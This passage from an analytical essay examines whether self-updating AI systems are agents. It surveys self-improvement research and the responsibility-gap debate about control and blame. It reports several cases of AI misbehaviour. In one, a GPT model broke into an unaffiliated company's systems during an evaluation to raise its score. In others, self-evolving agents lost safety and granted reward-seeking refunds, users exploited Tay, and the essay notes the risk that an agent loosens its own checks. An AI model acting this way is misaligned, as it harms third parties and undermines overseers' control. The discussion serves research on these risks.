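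Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil instead treat an agent's actions as its own, or "authentic", if they trace back to what it has learned and experienced as an individual. They require neither life nor consciousness. In their model, an agent's actions and the goals it forms depend on the history it can draw on, what it is able to do, and its surroundings. Those actions and goals then change all three factors. They conclude that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that adding memory and tools to them might be a way to build one.

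This account treats the bacterium, the other account's standard example of an agent, as a standard example of a non-agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a single-celled organism's response to something like light seems to depend on its kind and not on what it has learned, so its behaviour is not authentic. Dretske also required that an individual's learning explain what it does, but he was concerned with how a state comes to control behaviour, not with where the final goal comes from.

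C's choice of when to start heating is authentic to some extent, because it depends on what C has learned about this house, but its goal is not, because no amount of experience would change the target. A language model that developers train by reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Its experience shapes what it pursues, and two copies with different training may pursue different things, but its developers choose the rewards and usually the tasks. One could reasonably say that the resulting goals are the model's, in the sense that they now guide what it does, but deny that the model had any part in forming them. People are in a similar position with the goals they acquire as small children, but unlike the model, they can later examine a goal their parents gave them and drop it.

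### What would make a difference in kind

The abilities to distinguish one's own effects from other changes, notice a bad model and choose what to learn all come in degrees. An engineer could turn C into D by adding one test or one possible variable at a time, and no single addition would obviously produce a new kind of system. Static software can also have limited versions of these abilities. For example, a fault-finding program might choose which component to test next, separate the effect of its test signal from background noise, report that none of its stored faults fits the results, and then erase everything before the next job.

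Re-description is a better candidate. C becomes better at heating one house but no better at learning. A system that could take apart what it had learned about wind and use the pieces to learn about something else would also improve at learning, and a longer winter would never give C that ability. But the distinction may be between two kinds of knowledge, either of which a learning system can have, rather than between two kinds of system. McClelland stresses that, for Karmiloff-Smith, re-description happens separately in each area of knowledge, once a child has mastered that area. The same child may be able to rework what she knows about houses but not yet what she knows about French articles.

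Norms that arise from upkeep separate the bacterium, even if it never learns anything, from C, D and a language model, so they don't separate learners from static software. To get a boundary that depends on learning, we would have to combine standards of a system's own with re-description, and require the system to examine what it counts as success and revise it because of what it has learned. People can do this, at least sometimes, but D cannot, even though it could learn more about the house than its owner knows. If the owner moved out and forgot to turn down the dial, D would keep heating the empty rooms to 19°C while improving its estimates.

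## What happens when current systems update themselves

Researchers have built language-model systems that change their own weights, code or memory, and have measured the results. Scores before and after an update are evidence about growth. Ownership depends more on which parts of the update people supplied. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all such changes with one update rule, U:

U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁)

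θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes and reusable skills, and e for the experience it learns from. In a frozen model, θ stays the same and only s changes.

### A model that writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the text for its own next round of training. When the model receives a short factual passage, it lists things that follow from the passage, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make both the passage and the list more probable. The researchers then ask the model questions about the passage without showing it again.

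An outer loop of reinforcement learning improves the lists. For each passage, the model writes five lists, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each. It scores the copies on the questions, then trains the original model to write more like the list that produced the best copy. After two rounds of 50 passages each, accuracy on new passages was as follows:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
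|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. The model's own notes helped, and they helped more after it had practiced writing them. But with one passage at a time, notes by GPT-4.1 worked nearly as well as the practiced notes, so a model can gain most of the benefit from lessons it did not write. The untrained model could already understand these passages when they were in its context, so the gain was limited to retaining that information without the passage.

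In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on puzzles with coloured grids, for example by rotating the examples or changing the size of each weight adjustment. It made five attempts at each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%) succeeded. Before reinforcement learning, 8 of 40 succeeded, and without weight updates, none did. The best settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that good settings could solve, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to choose its settings, but it doesn't show how widely this would work.

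People still supplied most of U. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, a self-edit could in principle be any program, but SEAL's edits only provide data and settings for a fixed training procedure. People also wrote the questions that defined success. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could draft its own questions while the passage is still in context, which would give it some part in defining success.

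### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite the software around a model without changing the model's weights. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin version makes the change and then tests whether it helps.

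The process starts with one coding agent, which has a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. A fixed outer program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the modified copy can still edit code, it joins the archive.

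After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems tested from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Both agents used the same model, so having seen problems in training could have raised both scores, though better tools might also help a model apply a solution it had already seen.

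Results on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, give some independent support. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected, because the best of many agents was chosen by its score on a small sample. When the original agent did all the rewriting, early gains soon tapered off. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change could hold back all later versions.

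This process improves a lineage of agents, much as a breed of dog can become faster over generations, and it is hard to identify an individual that grew. An agent that rewrites itself produces a changed copy, while the original stays in the archive as it was. The line leading to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

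The new code also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The improvement therefore depends partly on the code, which engineers can transfer between models, and partly on how well a particular model can use it.

### Getting better at improving

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handwritten step determined how agents looked for improvements, and no agent could change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

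On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers also tried two jobs that need different skills from editing code. In the first, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its accuracy rose from 0 to 0.710. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A reviewer program built by people scored 0.630. In the second, the agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the meta agent locked, the scores were 0 for predicting acceptances and 0.213 for writing reward functions. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these jobs scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

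The more important test was whether experience improving agents for these jobs would help with an unfamiliar one, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The researchers took meta agents from the earlier runs, prevented them from changing further, and let each make 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The best graders scored 0.630, while those made by the original meta agent scored 0. Transferring only the experienced meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent. The experienced meta agents had added records of past scores and notes on which changes had worked.

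Unlike Controller C, the hyperagents apparently became better at learning in a way that carried over to another subject. But the initial graders also scored 0 because of their output format, so some of the advantage may come from overcoming that problem. The head start also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

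*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that existing self-improving agents depend mainly on fixed learning loops designed by people. Hyperagents let the agent control one part of that loop, but they cannot decide that predicting which papers get accepted is a poor goal and that the agent should learn to judge whether papers are correct instead.

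### Agents that keep a memory

In *Learning on the Job*, the software updates after receiving feedback on a completed task, condensing the feedback into short notes for the frozen agent's memory. The feedback can be as simple as "correct" or "incorrect", and whoever or whatever gives it determines what counts as success. With corrections, which are more detailed, the success rate of the stronger of two models rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

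A rising score doesn't by itself show that memory caused the rise. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the agent with the same model in several other conditions. Running the model without memory shows what it could already do. Putting its whole history in the context shows whether selecting and organising the notes adds anything beyond having more text. Giving it a fixed reference library tests whether the notes need to accumulate, and giving it the same amount of computation as the agent rules out extra thinking time as the cause.

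Agents with memory systems often do worse than simpler setups. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark on which an agent that kept only recent history in its context did better than several with purpose-built memories. In another study, a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. The harm depended on how much the model had written, and no single bad note was responsible. *AdMem* (2026) found that long-term memory helped over many tasks when similar situations recurred. An agent can therefore gain from a growing memory, but the gain depends on which situations it meets next and how well its notes are maintained.

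A system can learn in one part and act in another. In the setup of *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), each task starts a fresh session of a frozen model, which can read a shared memory but cannot add, change or delete anything in it. The memory is curated separately. The session therefore learns nothing that outlasts it, and the memory has no effect until a session reads it. If this setup contains a learning agent, that agent is the whole system, including the model, the memory and the curation.

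### Training on the problem at hand

In 2026, much of the new work on learning during use looked at changing a model's weights after release. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers in this area and described a continuum of timescales between using a frozen model and fully retraining it. At the fast end, *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates some of a model's weights while the model processes its input. This method improved a fairly small model's performance on tasks with very long contexts.

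*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single hard problem. In a programming contest for graphics processors, the model's solutions improved over about fifty training steps until they beat the best human entry. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. The training is designed to produce one excellent solution, not to teach the model skills for other problems, so success on the contest is poor evidence of wider growth.

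Changing the weights may not be necessary. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the same discovery software but replaced the weight updates with an evolving memory, and also ran it with neither. They concluded that memory was an effective alternative that needed less computation, at least in the settings they tried.

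*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) divides the work between two models. A small model learns during use to propose changes to a solution, and a larger, frozen model writes the full solution. The resulting discovery is hard to credit to a single learner, because the small model is the only one that learns but could not reliably write the program without the large one.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

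Updates can also take abilities away. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updating the weights after each one and testing the model on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this loss, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things, so an adjustment that helps with the newest passage may change weights that the model needs for an older one.

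Forgetting is sometimes useful. When C lowers its estimate of the boiler's strength after the owner fits a weaker one, it loses the old estimate, which no longer matters. But if the owner alternates between two boilers, C has to relearn the strength after every switch. A controller that stored an estimate for each boiler would avoid this, much as an agent that keeps separate notes can add one without overwriting the others.

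A network can also lose what engineers call plasticity, meaning that it gets worse at learning anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) showed that this loss could be severe over a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks. Some existing methods greatly reduced it, including one that shrinks the weights and adds a little noise. Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies of neurons that go dormant and of changes in the curvature of the error that training is meant to reduce.

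Loss of plasticity is a direct problem for the claim that a system's range grows simply because it keeps learning, which implies that a longer history should help it learn the next thing. In these networks, a longer history could make learning the next task harder, even when every task was new and there was plenty to learn.

### When more capacity weakens learning

Self-editing can cause another problem if a system keeps enlarging the set of rules it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a theorem about this problem, which they call the utility-learning tension. An edit can look better to the agent now while weakening the conditions that make learning reliable.

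Suppose a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by fitting a polynomial and checking whether it is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the learner can match any labels on d + 1 points. The largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, which here is d + 1. With 20 noisy examples, a learner that raises the degree whenever doing so improves its fit may reach degree 19. It could then match all 20 labels even if they were random, so the perfect fit would be no reason to trust its prediction for the next point.

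The theorem applies to all the rules that an agent's way of editing itself could lead it to, collected into one family G. The agent can learn reliably if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

"Reliably" means that, for any chosen accuracy and level of confidence, some number of examples is enough to come that close to the best rule in G with that confidence, whatever process generates the examples. Limiting the family of rules in each version of the agent doesn't guarantee this. If every version contained just one rule, each would have a VC dimension of zero, but infinitely many versions together could still contain rules for every possible labelling.

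Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the loss from any error is bounded, and that any validation examples are independent of the training examples. They also analyse one kind of self-modification at a time. An agent that repairs software breaks the first assumption, because its actions affect what it sees next. Crossing the boundary removes only a worst-case guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well without one, and the theorem does not imply that a particular self-editing agent will fail.

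They propose two checks on each edit. The edited system must do better on validation examples by a set margin, and its rules must belong to a family whose capacity was capped in advance. If the margin is large enough to allow for sampling error, then with high probability every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ. The number of accepted edits therefore cannot exceed

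(starting error − lowest possible error in the capped family) / τ

The system can accept at most ten edits if its error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is two percentage points. It can improve only within limits that somebody chose beforehand.

The checks themselves need protection, because an agent that can edit them may have a reason to loosen them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction, which also gives an agent only limited feedback to learn from. If an agent's edits have left it unable to generalise from such feedback, people may keep correcting it with little effect. This argument is theoretical and is also limited by the theorem's conditions.

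### Safety decline during updating

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents became less safe as they updated their models, memories, tools or ways of working. One method it studied, Absolute Zero, has a model invent programming tasks and train itself by solving them. All the models trained this way became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety declined gradually in a run of 200 steps, and it declined even when the invented tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

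Memory had a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and condensed its experience into strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%. Testing the agent with unrelated text of the same length in its context would help show how much of the decline in refusals came from what it had learned.

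A seemingly harmless change to the workflow could also make an agent less safe. Automatic optimisation on ordinary programming tasks produced a workflow that generates three answers and picks the best. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may be the most dangerous.

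The evidence on tools is different because it includes no safer earlier version of the agents for comparison. On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of the test cases, and the best agent refused only 7.28% of outside programs with hidden malicious code. These failures are serious, but they do not show that updating made the agents worse.

These declines are hard to describe as a sphere of agency simply growing or shrinking. The coding agent could presumably have written much of the harmful code before, so the range of things it could do may have hardly changed. But it became worse at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones and responding to them differently. A score that counted only completed tasks would show this change as an improvement.

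One of Shao and colleagues' simulations is better evidence for ownership than most of the benchmark gains. A customer-service agent stayed safe for about fifty rounds of conversation, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it was much less safe, apparently because it now associated refunds with good ratings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil trace an agent's authentic actions to its individual history. On their account, this habit arguably counts as the agent's own, because it came from the agent's dealings with customers and no designer chose it. However, the researchers supplied the ratings that made refunds look successful, and they measured safety on only ten test requests at a time.

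### Growth from one release to the next

The most striking figures for growing ability come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

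where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a third of tasks that take people 32 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The second horizon is more than 270 times as long as the first. But different companies trained the two models separately, and GPT-4 learned nothing from the work that produced Mythos, so the increase does not show that any individual model's horizon grew.

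METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that the margins of error were very wide and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. In March, METR (2026) reported that results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models neared the top of the scale, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that new models may appear there late or not at all.

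The more recent *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The tasks and conditions differ from METR's, so this does not mean that Astra is less capable than Mythos.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR usually runs models inside an agent scaffold, the software that lets a model take actions and see their results. A better scaffold could therefore raise a model's METR score without any change to its weights.

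### Copies and central updates

We usually know which person has learned something, because each person has one body and one continuous history. But a language model is a file that a company can run on many computers at once, so two users may be talking to the same weights in different sessions, each with its own context and perhaps saved notes. If one user teaches the system a better way to file invoices, the lesson may stay in that session, be saved in that user's notes or, after retraining, reach every user.

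*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that collects records of a deployed agent's work and uses a separate service to train the model on them while the agent keeps working. If a company gave the new weights to thousands of other agents, those agents would act on what the model had learned from work they hadn't done.

Central updates can also make a copy worse at its own job. Suppose the maker of Controller C connects two houses to a server. The boiler adds 0.6 degrees every ten minutes in one house and 0.3 in the other, and each controller has learned the right figure for its house. The server averages the figures and sends 0.45 to both controllers. On a morning when it is 15°C indoors and 5°C outdoors, each controller starts the heating two hours and ten minutes before the house should reach 19°C. That is forty minutes too early for the house with the strong boiler and an hour and forty minutes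 too late for the other. An update that pooled what both controllers had learned about wind might have helped them equally.

The individual could be the weights, a session, an agent with its saved memory, or the whole service. The weights of one release do not grow unless somebody trains them further. A session can learn a good deal, but it usually ends within hours or days. An agent with its own memory comes closest to an individual that learns over time, though an engineer can copy it, let the copies learn different things, and delete one. The whole service is the broadest choice and shows the most growth, because it includes retraining and new releases. But it also includes the staff who choose the data and decide what to release, so it is harder to say that the growth belongs to the AI system.

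### What tools and permissions add

A frozen system gains reach when somebody gives it new tools or permissions, just as Controller C would if an electrician connected it to the window blinds. For example, an office assistant built on a frozen model might be able to read the staff calendar but not move meetings until an administrator gives it permission.

Self-updating systems can become more skilled while their reach stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent could already run any command its isolated environment allowed. Its descendants added tools for viewing a few lines of a file or replacing one phrase, which made them more reliable at edits they could already make clumsily. The researchers ran every agent in the same kind of isolated environment, with limited network access, so even the best agent could not use its skill on anyone else's computer.

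Agents that write and keep their own tools are better evidence that a system can bring about its own growth. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. A new tool can make a result achievable in practice, especially if it replaces a long series of steps at which the agent usually fails. But the tool normally runs with the permissions the agent already has. If the office assistant wrote an excellent program for rearranging meetings, the program would work only while the administrator kept the box ticked.

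## Control and responsibility after release

An administrator who can withdraw an office assistant's permissions has some control over it, even if she can't predict which meetings it will try to move. Some writers think this kind of control is too weak once a machine learns. They think learning systems differ from ordinary programs because their makers no longer determine what the systems do.

### Wiener and Samuel

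The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was checkers programs like the one Arthur Samuel of IBM described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and compared the positions it could reach.

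The learning machine Wiener describes scores game positions by weighted factors and periodically stops to work out which weights fit the games it won. Suppose it gives a weight of 3 to each piece it is ahead and 1 to each move open to it. A position one piece ahead with two open moves scores 5, and a level position with six open moves scores 6, so it chooses the second. If it then uses its record of games to lower the weight on open moves to 0.4, the scores become 3.8 and 2.4, and it chooses the first. The programmer chose the factors and the method of adjustment, but the 0.4 came from the games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these machines could clearly beat their programmer. He concluded that they escape their maker's "completely effective control".

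Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried mostly that they might not understand it in time to stop it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because they get no information about where their limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In another example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who realizes he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory doesn't have to be a learning system for this to happen, so part of Wiener's warning applies equally to static software.

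That September, Samuel replied in *Science* that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the passage. Samuel (1981) held to this view in comments on an earlier Wiener paper, calling Wiener's fears largely unjustified and accusing Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

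Samuel and Wiener were mostly defending compatible claims. The weight of 0.4 follows from the programmer's rules, as Samuel would insist, but the programmer may still lose to the program that uses it. Samuel's sense of "put in" covers everything that Turing's complete rule would ever produce, whether or not anybody foresaw it. Wiener was right that this gives the programmer little practical control. But he also compared the machine to a clever slave who ends up dominating his master, and the checkers programs don't support that comparison, because a slave has purposes of his own and the programs only got better at the game people had set them.

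### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, a former programmer, turned the loss of control into an argument about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To have that control, they must be able to predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict well enough what a machine that learns in use will do.
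4. So nobody is justly responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

The premise about prediction comes from his account of operating manuals. A manual describes how a device will behave, and so passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps changing its own behaviour cannot have a complete manual.

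In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but not that the elevator will pick up this man today. The system also makes errors as it learns, because it has to try alternatives to find out which work. Matthias adds that society can't simply give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs. In a later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), he argues that people cannot supervise these machines, given their speed, memory and wider range of sensors. He told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution.

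### Prediction and control

The premise about prediction does little to separate learning systems from static software, as the heating controllers show. The makers of Controller B, which uses a factory formula, cannot say when it will start the boiler next January because they do not know what the weather will be. They could work it out from the previous week's temperatures. The makers of Controller C, which learns, could do the same, but they would need all its past readings.

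Large static programs can also be unpredictable because they have too many combinations of settings to test. A program with sixty on-off settings has about 10^18 combinations, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years. Matthias's description of the traditional programmer as controlling every detail and able to identify and fix any error is plausible for a page of code but not for a program of this size.

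Some of his cases don't depend on learning after release. He describes a neural network used to detect lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers could not predict each diagnosis, but they controlled the balance of its errors by deliberately making it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. He also describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that learns nothing and falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. He says nobody is responsible for the loss and society bears the cost. Such cases existed before learning systems, though learning may make them more common.

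Learning does make failures harder to investigate. If B starts too late, an engineer can reproduce the failure by running the same formula on the same temperatures. C's estimates may have changed by the time somebody complains, so the engineer needs a copy saved on the morning of the failure, and whether one exists depends on the maker.

Control also requires less prediction than Matthias suggests. C's maker could add a fixed rule that switches the boiler on whenever the house falls to 5°C, regardless of what C has learned. The maker still could not predict C's starting times, but could stop C from letting the pipes freeze, as long as the boiler and thermometer worked. An elevator company could give priority to any call that has waited five minutes. Matthias is right that a good average wait guarantees nothing to the man on the 34th floor, but this rule would make a very long wait much less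 likely for him. Fixed rules work less well when nobody can specify the harm in advance, as with a chatbot, where no list of forbidden phrases covers every cruel thing it might write.

### Choosing to release a learner

Matthias mentions in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But the point is hard to set aside, because people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they could not predict the particular harm. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it knocks over a child, even though they could not have known which child it would be.

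The same reasoning applies to his example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then injures a child. Its makers could not have predicted when the injury would happen or which child would be hurt, but they could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might run into somebody, and they could have capped its speed.

This doesn't close the gap completely. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish responsibility for delegating control to a system from direct responsibility for the choices it then makes. If a maker tests carefully, sets sensible limits and warns buyers, and a rare accident happens anyway, there may be nobody to blame. Somebody can still owe compensation, because a society can make companies pay for certain harms without finding them at fault. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

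### Replies to the gap

Gunkel (2017) sorts the replies into three groups. The first treats machines as tools and keeps responsibility with people, the second tries to give machines some moral competence, and the third spreads responsibility across people and machines.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, develops the first reply in detail, denying that there is a gap. He argues that people choose every learning system's initial objective and its training data, decide where to deploy it, give it instructions, and monitor the results or fail to. For any harm, a court can ask whose choices these were, whether they caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how to divide the liability. In one of his cases, a health programme's algorithm gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. The designers had made it predict past spending instead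 of medical need. Nobody intended the result, but that choice fairly clearly produced it.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the individual rolls. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the chance of damage is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08%, for each set of five rolls. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is the chance of rolling one particular number five times.) The maker should expect this to happen about eight times in 10,000 sets, and not knowing when it will happen is a poor excuse for giving no warning.

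Hilbert thinks the chain of human intention would break only if a system replaced its own goals with goals that nobody could trace to earlier human input, which no existing system can do. This test is too strict. People's goals also trace back to parents and teachers, yet we stop holding parents responsible for their children once they grow up. So tracing a goal to its source is not enough to determine who is responsible for what someone does with it. Hilbert also concedes that injured people may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model, and that liability rules built around the moment of sale fit later changes badly. He proposes that when a foreseeable kind of harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care. He therefore accepts part of Matthias's practical complaint, but not Matthias's conclusion.

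*The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes a car factory that runs by itself after a person presses a button. If its robots adapt in an unforeseen way and build something else, it seems unfair to put all the blame on the person who pressed the button. This argument is convincing about that person, but it doesn't show that the people who designed robots that could depart from the plan, or who decided to use them, are blameless.

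Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider whether a machine could itself become responsible. They think it would have to respond to reasons, which includes explaining what it did and understanding criticism as a reason to do better. They leave open whether future reinforcement learners could do this. It might make sense to hold a machine that learns from correction to account if the purpose is to improve its behavior, but it would not if the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer and the machine cannot suffer.

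### Unpredictability and agency

Kasirzadeh and McGeer define a responsibility gap as a case in which a system acts as an intentional agent, cannot fittingly be held responsible, and has no human suitably connected to its choices. Because agency is part of this definition, anyone using it has to establish that the machine is an agent before claiming a gap, and citing the gap as evidence of agency would be circular.

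Matthias writes that designers gradually transfer control "to the machine itself", though he doesn't define the responsibility gap this way. He soon adds that the programmer transfers part of the control to the environment, which is a different claim. When a river changes course after a dam fails, the engineers have lost control of the water, but the river has not gained control of itself. To show that control has passed to a machine, we would need evidence about how the machine selects its actions, such as whether it tries different ones when its current ones stop working.

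A die is unpredictable, but it does not choose how it lands. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which pick each word partly at random. It argues that moral responsibility requires agency structured by reasons and commitments, not just a part in causing something. Someone who doubts that all agency requires this much can still accept that randomness supplies none of it. Floridi and Sanders's much less demanding account requires that an agent be able to change its own rules, but not that its makers be unable to foresee the results.

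A system can also behave surprisingly without learning anything after release. Hilbert describes a GPT model that broke into an unaffiliated company's systems during a security evaluation to try to get a higher score. Its operator had deliberately disabled its safety controls. Hilbert's account does not depend on the model having learned anything during the four and a half days of the attack. The model's continued efforts to raise its score are better evidence of agency than people's surprise at what it did.

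Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, credits machines with agency more readily. He proposes treating agency as the ability to exert influence and bring about effects, and allows that processes and structures without intentions can have it. He adds that agency is more than cause and effect, because an agent must in some sense be the author of its effects, though not necessarily a personal one. On this account learning systems are agents, but a static program that sets a million people's tax bills seems to be one too.

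### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows why it matters where a machine's behaviour came from. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. Users had found that Tay would repeat what they typed if they told it to, and some of the worst messages were copies made this way. A program with no memory could have produced those, although people often describe Tay as a machine that learned hatred from the public. Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. These might have come from its conversations that day or from material it already had, and Microsoft's public explanation was not detailed enough to settle which.

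Microsoft apologised and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack on its chatbot Tay. It had built filters and tested Tay with various groups of users, but had not prepared for people working together to abuse it. There is hardly a gap in responsibility for the copied messages, since users wrote them and Microsoft's software repeated them. If Tay did learn other abuse from its conversations, Microsoft had still chosen to let it learn in public from strangers on the internet.

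### How the law treats continued learning

The European Parliament took almost the opposite view from Matthias in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It proposed that the more a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It also wanted to distinguish skills gained through this training from those the robot acquired by itself, and held that for the time being a human must be responsible. The resolution asked for legislation but was not binding.

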